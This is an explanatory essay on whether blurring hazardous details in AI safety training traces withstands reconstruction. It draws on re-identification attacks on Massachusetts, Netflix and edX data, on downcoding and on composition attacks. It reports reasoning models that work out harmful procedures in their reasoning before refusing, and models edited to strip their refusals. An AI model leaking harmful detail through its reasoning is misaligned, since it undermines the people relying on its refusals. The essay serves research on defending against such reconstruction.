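# Can generalizing hazardous details in safety training data withstand reconstruction attacks?

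## What it means to generalize a hazardous detail, and what counts as reconstruction

Safety training data are the texts that developers use to teach an AI model how to handle dangerous requests. They include sample requests, sample answers and, for models that reason in writing before they answer, sample reasoning. Some of these texts contain details that developers want to keep out of the model's answers, such as an exact quantity or the order of the steps. Before training on such text or sharing it with other researchers, a developer could replace each dangerous detail with a broader description. Statistical agencies and hospitals have long done this with personal records, replacing a birth date with a birth year or a postal code with a region, but attackers have repeatedly identified the people in them. It is an open question whether broader descriptions would hide a hazardous technical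 detail any better, and the answer depends a good deal on who is trying to recover the detail and what counts as recovering it.

### How dangerous details get into safety data

*AdvChain* (2025), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, describes the usual training example as a harmful request, a chain of safe reasoning that identifies the risk, and a short safe answer, typically a refusal. The chain of reasoning is a training trace, a written record of step-by-step reasoning or action used to train a model. Such datasets can be small. *R1-ACT* (2025) used 1,000 examples, with 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each of its traces restates the problem, judges whether the request is harmful, and then moves on to a solution.

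An example like that need not contain anything dangerous, except perhaps the request. But some datasets include harmful answers so that a model can learn what to avoid. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) took about 5,000 harmful requests from one of these, the Circuit Breaker set, and replaced the detailed harmful responses with refusals. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) cut further, leaving one sentence stating the problem, one explaining why the request is harmful, and a stock rejection, with no final answer. It did this to save computation rather than to remove hazardous details, but the researchers saw no loss of safety or reasoning performance, so at least some safety training can do without the details.

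Developers of moderation tools cannot remove as much hazardous detail from their training data, because a detector must be trained on examples of what it should detect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, built a detector for unsafe reasoning from 7,000 pairs of requests and reasoning traces. Their highest danger label applies only to traces with actionable instructions.

The least visible route is through the model that writes the traces. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two AI judges scored the reasoning and the final answer separately, from 1 to 5, on twenty safety principles. A response counted as a "leak" if its reasoning scored 4 or more on at least one principle while its answer stayed below 4 on all of them. In a typical leak, the model spends several paragraphs working out how to carry out the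 request, then politely refuses. Leak rates ranged from 0.02% (about 8 prompts) to 3.05% (about 1,250) across the models. These rates are low, but a developer who collects traces by running a model on harmful requests and checks only the final answers would let all of these leaks through.

Moderation models are worse at checking reasoning than at checking requests or final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 5,000 sets of request, reasoning and answer and tested 18 moderation models on them. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (100 is perfect), was 75.8 on requests, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning. For the few models that explain their verdicts, *TRACE* also measured how far the explanation overlapped with the unsafe words themselves. The best score on reasoning was 14.9 out of 100. Some of that shortfall must come from format,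 since a model can describe a problem correctly without quoting it. But replacing a dangerous detail requires finding it first, and these tools are poor at locating it.

The labelers in that study marked 46% of the traces unsafe. Two of the four models that wrote the traces were copies edited to remove their refusals, so this rate is not typical of unmodified models. The researchers still published the dataset, with a warning that someone could use it to train a harmful model and a term forbidding that use.

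### Generalization, suppression and a loaf of bread

The standard vocabulary comes from the protection of personal data. *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression* (Sweeney, 2002) defines generalization as replacing a value with a less specific one that is still consistent with it. Suppression means not releasing the value at all. The paper orders the options for each kind of value from most to least specific: the postal code 02138 becomes 0213\*, then 021\*\*, and finally \*\*\*\*\*. The last step is suppression, so in this scheme deleting a value is the extreme case of generalizing it.

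The same operation can be applied to a procedure, such as a bread recipe. Suppose the full recipe calls for 500 grams of flour, 350 of water, 10 of salt and 5 of dried yeast, baked for 35 minutes at 230 °C. Suppression would delete the numbers or the whole recipe, while generalization might leave "mix flour, water, salt and yeast, let the dough rise, bake hot until done". This version is still accurate, and it is better than a blank because a reader or a model can learn from it roughly how bread is made.

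An experienced baker can easily restore the numbers in a generalized bread recipe. Bakers measure ingredients as a share of the flour, and they know that salt is usually about 2% and water often 60 to 75%. They also know what temperature "hot" means for bread. This knowledge is auxiliary information, meaning anything an attacker knows from outside the protected data.

Suppose the recipe also had an unusual step, such as holding back a tenth of the water until after ten minutes of kneading. "Mix flour, water, salt and yeast" hides that step far better than "bake hot" hides the temperature, because few people would guess the step. So equally vague wording can protect one detail and leave another easy to guess, depending on how predictable each is to someone who knows the field.

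*Chain of Risk* uses generalization in its printed examples of unsafe exchanges. Li and colleagues kept the flow of each exchange and cut only the passages they judged directly operational, meaning those that would materially help someone cause harm. They often replaced a cut passage with a bracketed note. Some notes identify the kind of content removed, which is generalization, while others indicate only that ingredients or steps are missing, which is suppression. They made these cuts to publish the examples safely. Their experiments study unsafe reasoning and how to reduce it, not whether a knowledgeable reader could reconstruct the removed details.

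The line between "general" and "operational" is a judgment call, which *ReasoningShield* tries to define with a three-level scale. Safe traces score 0, and traces with actionable details, such as step-by-step guidance, score 1. Traces that give partial or conceptual information about a harmful method but lack the specifics needed to carry it out score 0.5. A well-generalized trace might easily score 0.5. When Li and colleagues had to reduce their scale to safe or unsafe for comparison with other tools, they counted the middle level as unsafe, though they let users of their detector decide otherwise.

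### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

Removing names from a table does not make it anonymous. Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) describes how organizations often strip out names, addresses and telephone numbers and mistakenly treat the result as anonymous, even though the remaining columns still match another dataset that has the names. A set of columns that can single out a person in this way is called a quasi-identifier. The classic example is the combination of birth date, postal code and gender.

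Sweeney formalized a remedy called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous when every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k records. In the invented table below, the quasi-identifier is postal code plus birth year.

| Record | Original postal code | Released postal code | Birth year | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138 | 0213\* | 1964 | chest pain |
| 2 | 02139 | 0213\* | 1964 | back pain |
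| 3 | 02141 | 0214\* | 1965 | asthma |
| 4 | 02142 | 0214\* | 1965 | asthma |

Every record is unique with the original codes, but each combination occurs twice with the released codes, so the released table satisfies k-anonymity for k = 2. Someone who knows that a neighbor in the table was born in 1964 and lives in 02138 finds two matching records and has an even chance of guessing which is the neighbor's. If the neighbor was instead born in 1965 and lives in 02141, both matching records list asthma, so the attacker learns the complaint without learning which record is the neighbor's.

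NIST (2023), the United States standards institute, distinguishes these failures in its guidance on government data. Identity disclosure means picking out the record, and attribute disclosure means learning the complaint. It also describes a third kind, inferential disclosure, in which a release lets someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they otherwise could. Later refinements of k-anonymity require some variety among the sensitive values in each group, which would rule out records 3 and 4 as they stand.

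Sweeney also proposed a way to measure how much information the blurring removes. A cell's loss is the number of rungs it has been moved up divided by the height of its ladder, and a table's precision is one minus the average loss. In the table above, the postal codes have been moved up one rung of three and the birth years none, so precision over those two columns is 1 − (1/3 + 0)/2, or about 0.83. Precision measures the loss to an honest user, but it is a very poor guide to how hard an attacker must work to recover the original values. When "230 °C" is blurred to "hot", an honest novice loses a lot, while a baker loses almost nothing.

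No useful release can be proof against every possible attacker. NIST cites a proof by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor that for any useful output there is some auxiliary information that would turn it into a disclosure. The guidance therefore asks a relative question: did the inference about a person improve because the release used that person's data? The same test carries over to the recipe. If A is what the attacker already knows and G is the generalized text, the harm done by releasing G is the gap between two chances of success:

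P(success | A and G) − P(success | A)

This gap is close to zero for the experienced baker, who could already make bread without reading anything. It may also be small for someone who has never seen an oven. It is probably widest for people in between, who know enough to use an outline but could not have written one.

### Three attackers and three kinds of reconstruction

The attacker with the most information is someone who reads the dataset, whether the developer published it or somebody stole it. This person sees the general wording in context and can compare thousands of traces, so generalization is the only safeguard left to keep them from recovering the hazardous details.

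An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may never see the training text. But they can run the model without filters, retrain it or strip out its refusals, as in the edited copies that Wu and colleagues used. Against this attacker, generalizing the safety data helps only with details that the model would have learned from those data. It doesn't remove facts that the model already learned from the web text on which developers first train it.

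The attacker with the least access can only send queries to a model that the developer runs. Refusals, filters and monitoring all help keep the detail from this attacker, and generalizing the training text adds another layer of protection. The leak cases in *Chain of Risk* show that these protections can fail, at least where a service displays the model's reasoning.

Reconstruction means recovering the hidden detail or finding a working substitute, and it takes three forms. Verbatim reconstruction recovers the recipe's exact words, "35 minutes at 230 °C". The generalized text no longer contains them, but an older copy of the file or a model that memorized it might supply them. Inferred reconstruction uses "bake hot" and general knowledge to estimate "around 230, for a bit over half an hour". In functionally equivalent reconstruction, the baker tries different settings, such as 210 °C for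 45 minutes, and gets an equally good loaf without recovering the original ones.

For hazardous information the last kind matters most, because the harm comes from the result, not the wording. It is also the easiest to miss, since a test that searches the attacker's output for the original numbers would count the 210-degree loaf as a success for the defense. This kind of reconstruction has worked in practice. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that hiding a model's reasoning and showing only answers and short summaries did not stop others from producing substitute reasoning good enough to improve another model at mathematics, science and code.

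### Where the comparison with personal data may break

There are at least four reasons for care in using the long record of attacks on personal data to predict how well generalized hazardous details will withstand reconstruction. Some suggest that hazardous details will hold up better than personal data, and others suggest that they will hold up worse.

k-anonymity protects a name because only one of the k matching records is the right one, so an attacker who knows nothing else guesses it with probability 1/k. Generalizing a procedure may protect it less, because more than one specific version may work. If the general wording is compatible with k procedures and m of them work, a blind guess succeeds with probability m/k, which could be close to one even when k is large. For example, if 90 of 100 compatible baking procedures make bread, a blind guess succeeds 90% of the time.

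An attacker can also test a guessed procedure by trying it, as a baker can test a guessed recipe by baking the loaf. Confirming a guess that record 1 belongs to a neighbor requires some outside source. If each independent attempt at a procedure has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A real baker would do better by learning from each failure. Repeated attempts help the attacker less when each trial is slow, expensive, dangerous to the person who runs it or likely to attract attention.

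The value of generalizing a detail also depends on where else the information exists. A hospital record may exist in only one place, so protecting that copy protects the fact. A technical fact may also appear in textbooks, patents and papers, which give an attacker plenty of auxiliary information. But by the relative test above, a failure of the protection then does less harm. The details most worth generalizing are therefore both hard to guess and hard to find elsewhere, like the trick with the water.

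The last difference is which part of the data gets generalized. In Sweeney's scheme, the data holder generalizes the columns that could identify a person and publishes the medical complaint unchanged, because researchers need it. A hazardous trace has no person to identify, and the detail that needs hiding is the sensitive value itself. A rule modeled on k-anonymity would have to count something else, perhaps the number of substantially different procedures that fit the general wording. An expert would have to do the counting, and it is unclear whether they could do it reliably.

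### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to test directly whether an attacker can reconstruct hazardous details that have been generalized in safety traces, though informal work may exist, for instance on forums. There is related research on redaction. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), from the company Mphasis, scores redacted documents by the estimated likelihood that someone could recover the missing information, but it is meant for legal, medical and corporate documents. *RedacBench* (2026) is a general redaction benchmark with 514 texts, 187 security policies and 8,053 annotated propositions.

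The closest related work, *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026), concerns trade secrets. It tests whether a company can publish the working records, or traces, of its AI agents without revealing the methods in them. The study used 75 long tasks, from DNA sequence analysis to code review, and 154 written "skills" containing the formulas, thresholds and checks useful for those tasks. An AI model with access to the skills listed the items to protect, a person removed duplicates, and a second model rewrote the traces, replacing each protected item with a broader description. The attackers were other AI agents that read the published traces and then attempted the same tasks.

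The measure of success is close to the relative test described earlier. Agents made 68.0% of the possible progress on the tasks with no help, and 76.5% with the original skills. Agents that learned from raw traces recovered between 44.7% and 67.1% of that gap. Agents that learned from the rewritten traces recovered none of it on average and did slightly worse than agents with no traces, perhaps because vague advice can be worse than no advice. The rewritten text still contained 29.4% of the protected items.

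That is the best available evidence for generalization, but the result depended on the list of protected items. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the traces without the list, agents that distilled skills from the result still recovered 51.6% of the gap in tests with Claude Opus 4.6. Telling a model to make a text more general is evidently not enough; someone has to specify which details matter. The evidence is also limited because the attackers reused the traces as they found them and did not specifically try to undo the rewriting.

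The protection was weaker than average on the 17 hardest tasks, where specialized knowledge matters most. Agents that distilled skills from raw traces gained 6.5 points of progress over agents with no help, and agents that did the same with protected traces still gained 4.8. The protection looks better if only fully completed tasks count, since the gain was then 1.5 points with protected traces and 6.3 with raw ones, and two other ways of reusing the traces produced no gain. The number of traces also mattered. Opus 4.6 completed 49.8% of tasks with no traces, 47.8% with one protected trace to consult, and 52.5% with eight.

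## Linkage attacks on personal records, from Massachusetts hospital data to edX

Unlike the agents in the test by Xu and colleagues, people who attack personal records set out to undo the protection. They have done so since the 1990s, mostly through linkage, which means matching protected data with outside data. In the two most famous cases, the publishers had removed names and similar details but generalized nothing. Those attacks show how little information it takes to pick out a person, but they are weak evidence about generalization. A dataset of online students that Harvard and MIT released in 2014 is a fairer test, because experts had generalized it before release.

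### The governor of Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission buys health insurance for state employees. In the 1990s it held records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical visit. The commission deleted names and addresses and, believing that this made the data anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Both copies still included each patient's five-digit postal code, full birth date and sex.

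Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. It gave each voter's name and address, along with the postal code, birth date and sex that also appeared in the insurance data. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his postal code. Anyone who matched these attributes to the insurance data could find his diagnoses and medication. Sweeney had also estimated from 1990 census figures that postal code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 87% of the United States population.

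Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that the voter list could not have confirmed the match. It had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so Sweeney would not have known about a man who shared Weld's birth date but had not registered to vote. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's postal code, from which Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday. The voter list improves those odds because it rules out the men who had registered. If about 35% had not, which is Barth-Jones's figure for the city's adults, the chance rises to roughly 85%.

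In his account, news coverage made the match certain. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had read them could have found the right record without a voter list. This is a fair correction to a story that people often retell as proof that anyone can be re-identified. But it also creates a problem for defenders of de-identification, because it means that the visit date and diagnosis identified him. A publisher who had generalized the postal code, birth date and sex but left the medical columns unchanged would still have exposed Weld to newspaper readers.

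### Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the details that identified customers directly and left the ratings and their dates. Netflix told contestants that it had also altered some values, but *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) found no sign of significant alteration. Netflix also had not replaced ratings or dates with broader categories.

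Their attack starts from a few movies the attacker knows a person has watched, with rough ratings and dates. A program scores every record by how well it fits these clues, giving more weight to obscure movies because fewer people have rated them. It reports a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations. This guards against naming the wrong person when the right one is among the seven-eighths of subscribers whom Netflix left out.

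Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough.

The attack's tolerance for error makes this study more relevant to generalization than the Netflix data alone suggests. Vague dates in a dataset hinder an attacker about as much as vague dates in the attacker's own knowledge, and Narayanan and Shmatikov treat the two alike in their analysis. So if Netflix had replaced each date with the fortnight it fell in, the change would probably have protected few subscribers.

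To try the attack on real people, they took public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many users post under their own names. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they used only a few dozen users. The program matched two users to Netflix records, with the best candidate 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up in one case and 15 in the other. For nearly all the others, the gap was at most 2 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the matches with the users, but gaps as large as 28 and 15 are unlikely to be due to chance. One user's Netflix ratings allowed strong guesses about his politics and religion that his IMDb ratings did not.

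Under Sweeney's remedy, the publisher lists the columns that could identify someone and generalizes them. Narayanan and Shmatikov objected that no such list exists for a dataset of film ratings. Knowing that a person rated one particular film usually leaves hundreds of candidates, but a handful of films together identifies the person. The films an attacker knows about also differ from victim to victim. Ordinary text has the same problem, since any phrase might be the clue that somebody can use.

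### The defenders' reply

For *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched the literature up to October 2010 for attacks that had actually re-identified people, leaving out studies that only estimated the risk. They found fourteen. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, or 34% in the attacks on health data. However, many of the databases were small, and the margin of error was wide (from about 5% to 48% for the overall figure).

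El Emam and colleagues then asked whether the publishers had de-identified the data properly. Their standard was HIPAA, the United States health privacy law, which allows two ways to de-identify data. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the publisher removes or generalizes 18 kinds of detail. For example, the publisher keeps only the year of each date and the first three digits of each postal code (or 000 in areas with 20,000 people or fewer), and puts all ages of 90 and over into one category. Under the second, a statistical expert de-identifies the data, finds that the risk of re-identification is very low and documents the method.

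Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that met either standard. The Massachusetts data failed because the commission had not modified the birth date or postal code. The Netflix data would have failed Safe Harbor on its dates alone. El Emam and colleagues argue that attacks like these show only that improperly de-identified data can be re-identified. One of the two datasets that passed was a sample of British census records, for which researchers confirmed a small number of matches. The other was a set of 15,000 American health records prepared under Safe Harbor, in which attackers correctly re-identified two people, or 0.013%.

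This is right about what the famous attacks prove, but it is much weaker as evidence that proper de-identification works, because only one study of health data is left to support that claim. El Emam and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification either way, and advised publishers to back it up with agreements that forbid re-identification. They also had a stake in the answer. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added to their declared interests that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and stated that all four authors did paid or advisory work on de-identification for governments and businesses.

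*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a more recent paper on doctors' notes, still relies on the 0.013% figure, though it points out that none of the six attacks on health data involved clinical text.

El Emam and colleagues also require the attacker to verify a suspected match, for instance by asking the person or the data holder. Records contain errors and outside information goes out of date, so a match that looks perfect can still be wrong.

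### What the experts did to the edX data

edX is a platform for online courses that Harvard and MIT founded. In its first year 597,692 people registered for 17 of the two universities' courses, and a team from both wanted to publish the students' records for research. In MIT Open Learning's *MIT and Harvard release de-identified learning data from open online courses*, the Harvard researcher Andrew Ho hoped that the release would show that publishers could protect individuals and still let others replicate their findings.

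The team did far more than delete names. It replaced usernames with random numbers, deleted internet addresses, and generalized locations to countries or continents. It then suppressed other values and whole records until the data met its targets for k-anonymity with k = 5. That left 476,532 students in 16 courses. Professors of computer science and statistics with expertise in privacy oversaw the work, and the universities' lawyers guided it. The aim was to satisfy FERPA, the federal law on student records.

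The weak point was that the team checked the attributes in separate groups instead of all together. For each of the 16 courses, it checked gender, birth year, country, enrollment in that course and the number of forum posts there. Separately, it checked the full set of courses each student had taken.

Suppose that five Italian women born in 1986 took a course on poetry and five took one on programming, and none of them posted in either forum. Both groups pass, and so does the combination of courses if hundreds of students around the world took exactly those two. But if only one of the Italian women took both, anyone who knows all of this about her can still single out her record.

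In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) found that 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique on the combined attributes and 73,136 (15.3%) were in groups smaller than five. Many of the students had declined to give their gender, birth year or education, though, so a record with a blank birth year might belong to another Italian woman born in 1986. When Cohen treated every blank as a possible match, 9,125 students (1.9%) were still unique, and he calls these "unambiguously unique". The blanks students left, rather than the team's generalization, created the ambiguity that protected the others.

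An attacker need not know everything on the list. Cohen worked out how exposed the students were to people with more ordinary knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Unique students | Unambiguously unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows it all | every attribute in the team's checks | 33,925 | 9,125 |
| Acquaintance | gender, birth year, location, courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
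| Employer | gender, birth year, location, education, certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
| Classmate | number of forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

The classmate's row is small because only 7,251 students had posted. Twenty students had enrolled in all 16 courses, and any of them could have counted everyone's posts.

The data also failed one of the team's own checks. The set of courses each student took was supposed to be 5-anonymous, but 245 students were unique on that alone. The team had first made the sets of courses 5-anonymous and then deleted rows to pass the course-by-course checks. Cohen suspects that some of those deletions broke up groups that had already passed. Combined protections can fail in other ways when the releases come from different publishers.

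### Three matches on LinkedIn

A record that is unique in a dataset must still be linked to a name. To do this, Cohen used LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have completed, and paid $119.95 for a one-month recruiter's subscription. From the edX data, he picked 135 students with complete demographic details whose certificates, alone or combined with one of gender, birth year or location, made them unambiguously unique. He then searched LinkedIn by hand for people with the same certificates and checked whether their education and work history fitted the edX record.

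He found three people. The edX records revealed that each had also enrolled in at least one course without completing it, which they had not mentioned on LinkedIn.

Cohen was 90–95% confident in the matches. Most of his doubt came from having to infer ages from graduation dates and locations from jobs on LinkedIn. He estimated a risk of 1% or less that the true match was a student whom the team had deleted from the data. He could not confirm the matches with the students because his university's ethics board told him not to contact them. If the estimate applies to each match separately, the chance that all three are right is between 73% and 86%.

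A defender can find comfort in these numbers. Cohen chose students who should have been easy to find and still could not identify 132 of them. His three successes are about 0.0006% of the students in the dataset, a lower rate than the 0.013% that El Emam and colleagues considered very low. Under El Emam and colleagues' rule, those three may not count as successes, since nobody verified them.

The other 132 people still had unique records after the generalization. They escaped identification because Cohen could not find matching profiles with a cheap account and a small network of contacts. Some may have had no profile, and others may not have listed their certificates. A recruiter with a larger network would have seen more profiles, and more people may list their certificates after the data are released.

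Cohen also searched in the harder direction, from a record to a person somewhere on the internet. An employer would start with an applicant's résumé and look for the matching record. Such an employer could unambiguously single out 732 (4.5%) of the 16,224 students who had earned a certificate, and 333 of those had failed at least one course. So 3 of 135 is best read as the yield of one inexpensive search, and it is a poor estimate of how many students the data exposed.

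Whether the edX attack refutes the defenders depends on what "proper" de-identification means. The team followed the education department's guidance, and Cohen argues that it more or less met HIPAA's expert standard too, the main difference being that it judged the risk "low" where HIPAA requires "very small". A defender could answer that the experts made a plain mistake by leaving certificates and education out of their checks, even though edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to put certificates on people's profiles.

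That is true, and it is a bad mistake. But if a successful attack is enough to show that the work was improper, then no attack could ever count against proper work. El Emam and colleagues had avoided this problem by defining the standard by the procedure, and edX comes very close to meeting it. Sweeney's k-anonymity has the same weakness, because it explicitly assumes that data holders can tell which of their attributes also appear elsewhere. She conceded that they cannot always know what a recipient knows.

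After Cohen reported the first match, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one. People had downloaded the original more than 650 times in its first month.

### Undoing generalization without outside records

A publisher's remaining defense against experts picking the wrong columns is to treat every column as a possible identifier and generalize them all. The edX attack would then fail, because each student would match at least four others on every column.

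Cohen argues that even this may not be enough, because publishers generalize as little as the privacy rule allows in order to keep the data accurate. For example, *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how researchers prepared insurance claims from 113,000 patients for a public contest, using an algorithm to find what they called the "optimal generalizations". Cohen calls a release minimal if no part of it could be more specific without breaking the rule.

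His smallest example has four people and two yes-or-no columns, with 1 for yes. The publisher wants k = 2, so every combination in the table has to appear at least twice.

| Person | Old (original) | Rich (original) | Old (released) | Rich (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | \* |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | \* |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original table, persons 2 and 4 already match. Persons 1 and 3 are both old but differ in wealth, so the publisher replaces their wealth with an asterisk, which stands for "0 or 1". Now they match too, and the table is 2-anonymous on every column.

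An attacker who sees only the released columns can still learn something from the asterisks. If both old people had been rich, or neither had, the publisher could have printed the same value for both, 1 or 0, and they would still have matched. The publisher hid the values, so they must differ, and exactly one of the two is rich.

The attacker has now rebuilt the whole original table except for the order of the rows. It contains one old rich person, one old person who is not rich, and two people who are neither old nor rich. The first two are unique again, which the asterisks were meant to prevent. The attacker used only the knowledge that the publisher hid no more than necessary, without a voter list or LinkedIn. An outsider who knows both old people still can't tell which one is rich, but either of them could read the table and use their own wealth to work out whether the other is rich.

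Cohen calls this downcoding, because the attacker turns the publisher's broader categories back into more specific ones. Others had noticed earlier that minimality reveals information. *Transparent Anonymization* (Xiao, Tao and Koudas, 2010) describes an attack that exploits minimality and credits its discovery to Wong and colleagues in 2007. In the paper's example, a hospital lets no disease account for more than half of any group. It publishes a group of six patients in which two have gastritis and the other four each have a different disease. The attacker knows from a voter list who the six are, and that two of them, Cate and Don, have the same age and postal code.

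Cate and Don would have made a natural group of their own, but the hospital did not split them off. The other four can't have prevented the split, because no disease occurs often enough in the group to dominate them. The pair itself must have broken the rule, which means Cate and Don have the same disease. Only gastritis appears twice, so they both have gastritis.

Xiao and colleagues show that generalizing a little more than necessary does not always protect the data. They construct a method that produces one particular, needlessly vague table if and only if the original data have certain exact values. Anyone who knows the method and sees that table can work out all the data. Nobody would use such a method, but it shows that the choice of what to generalize can reveal the hidden values because it depends on them. They also design methods that remain safe when the attacker knows how they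 work.

### The theorem and whether it is contrived

Cohen proved that larger tables can have the same problem. His theorem covers every minimal, hierarchical method of k-anonymity. In a hierarchical method, the publisher replaces values with broader categories from a fixed ladder, such as city, state and country. For any k of 2 or more, there is a data distribution and a ladder for which every method the theorem covers is open to downcoding. The attacker knows k, the number of records, the ladder and the distribution, but has no outside records about the individuals. The theorem also requires the number of columns to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of records.

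In the more natural of two versions, the attacker narrows down at least three-eighths of the columns in a fixed fraction of the records, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as the table grows. In the other, the attacker recovers every value in every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but Cohen acknowledges that this version's data and ladder are more contrived.

The natural version works on data that fall into clusters. Suppose a cluster has ten records and k = 10. Nine of the records stay within a narrow band around the cluster's center in every column. The tenth varies more and falls outside the band in about half the columns. The ladder has one rung for the narrow band, one for the rest of the cluster's range, and one above both for the whole range.

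To make all ten records identical, the publisher has to replace the narrow band with the whole range in each column where the tenth record falls outside the band. The method generalizes no more than necessary, so the other columns keep the narrow band. The attacker can therefore infer that the tenth record lies outside the band in exactly the columns that show the whole range, and that the other nine records lie inside it in every column. The attacker learns which band each value is in, but not the exact number.

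How much of a table this exposes depends on how many clusters have exactly k records, exactly one of which scatters. By Cohen's bound, the share is more than one in thirty for k up to 15. That is a real breach, but most records in a large table could stay as generalized as before.

Cohen expected critics to call his data specially constructed, and he gives two answers. First, defenders treat k-anonymity on every column as protective whatever the data look like, so even one artificial counterexample proves that its safety rests on an unstated assumption about the data. Second, he argues that the clusters are not so artificial. An analyst with a very wide table might well look for clusters of about k similar records and build the categories around them, which could easily produce the conditions for the attack.

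The first answer seems decisive against treating k-anonymity as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an ordinary release is in danger. The second answer only makes that danger plausible. Cohen did not downcode the edX data or any other real release. He lists several free anonymization programs and says that, to his knowledge, none of them guarantees minimal output. He leaves open which kinds of data are vulnerable, whether a publisher could test for the vulnerability, and whether anyone can demonstrate the attack on a real release.

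### Text generalized "just enough"

Like a statistical agency, a developer who generalizes hazardous details has reason to remove as little detail as possible, because vaguer data is less useful. A model learns less from vague traces, so the developer would naturally tell whoever rewrites them to blur only what is dangerous, and only as far as necessary.

The logic of the Old/Rich table applies to that instruction. Suppose a rewriter of baking traces keeps oven temperatures up to 220 °C and writes "hot" for anything higher. A reader who knows this rule, or guesses it from the traces that say 180 or 200, learns from the word "hot" that the temperature is above 220. A rule is safer when the decision to blur does not depend on the value. Writing "hot" for every temperature would reveal much less, but the developer would also lose the harmless numbers.

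The pattern of blurring can also show where the hidden detail is. If a recipe gives every quantity to the gram and then says "add the remaining water at a suitable stage", the vague phrase stands out much as the blurred columns did in Cohen's clusters. An attacker still doesn't know the right stage but knows which step to experiment with, which can save most of the work when there are ten steps to choose from.

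Cohen's deductions would not be certain for text, because they need a fixed hierarchy of categories, an exact rule and a program that follows the rule exactly. Text has no agreed hierarchy, and a person or model told to generalize "just enough" will remove too much detail in some places and too little in others. An attacker could infer from a vague phrase that the writer probably thought the detail was dangerous, but could not prove what the detail was. This inconsistency offers some protection, but nobody can measure it in advance.

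The edX team's mistake seems more likely to recur than a downcoding attack. Specialists drew up the team's list of items to hide, but they left out the certificates that students were posting in public. Protection in the test by Xu and colleagues also depended on a list of items to hide.

A low success rate would also be less reassuring for hazardous text than for personal records. An attacker who identifies 3 students out of 135 leaves the other 132 with their privacy, but if 135 traces all conceal the same dangerous step, recovering it from 3 of them makes its concealment in the other 132 useless.

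## Combining separately protected releases: the two-hospital experiment and differential privacy

The edX team's separate checks failed in combination within a single dataset. Protection can also fail when two publishers each follow their rules correctly and an attacker combines their releases. Privacy researchers use the term "composition" for the problem of how much protection survives such a combination. It matters for safety data because the same hazardous detail may appear in many traces or in several developers' datasets.

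### Two hospitals and one patient

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hypothetical hospitals in the same city that publish their discharge records independently. One table is 4-anonymous and the other is 6-anonymous. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postal code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals, so he looks up the group she must belong to in each table.

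| Hospital | Alice's group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 patients under 30, postal code 130\*\* | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Second | 6 patients under 35, postal code 130\*\* | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two), cancer (two) |

The first table leaves three possible conditions and the second leaves four. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis.

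This is an intersection attack, the simplest kind of composition attack. It works because the hospitals publish exact conditions and the employer can tell which group Alice is in. Both features are common in methods based on k-anonymity. Neither hospital could have prevented the attack by checking only its own table, because it would also have needed to know what every other holder of its patients' records had published or would publish later.

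### How often the attack works

To measure the danger, Ganta and colleagues used two sets of census records, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people). They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymized the samples separately. Occupation stood in for the diagnosis. The attacker knew which people were in both samples, along with their age, education, marital status and similar details.

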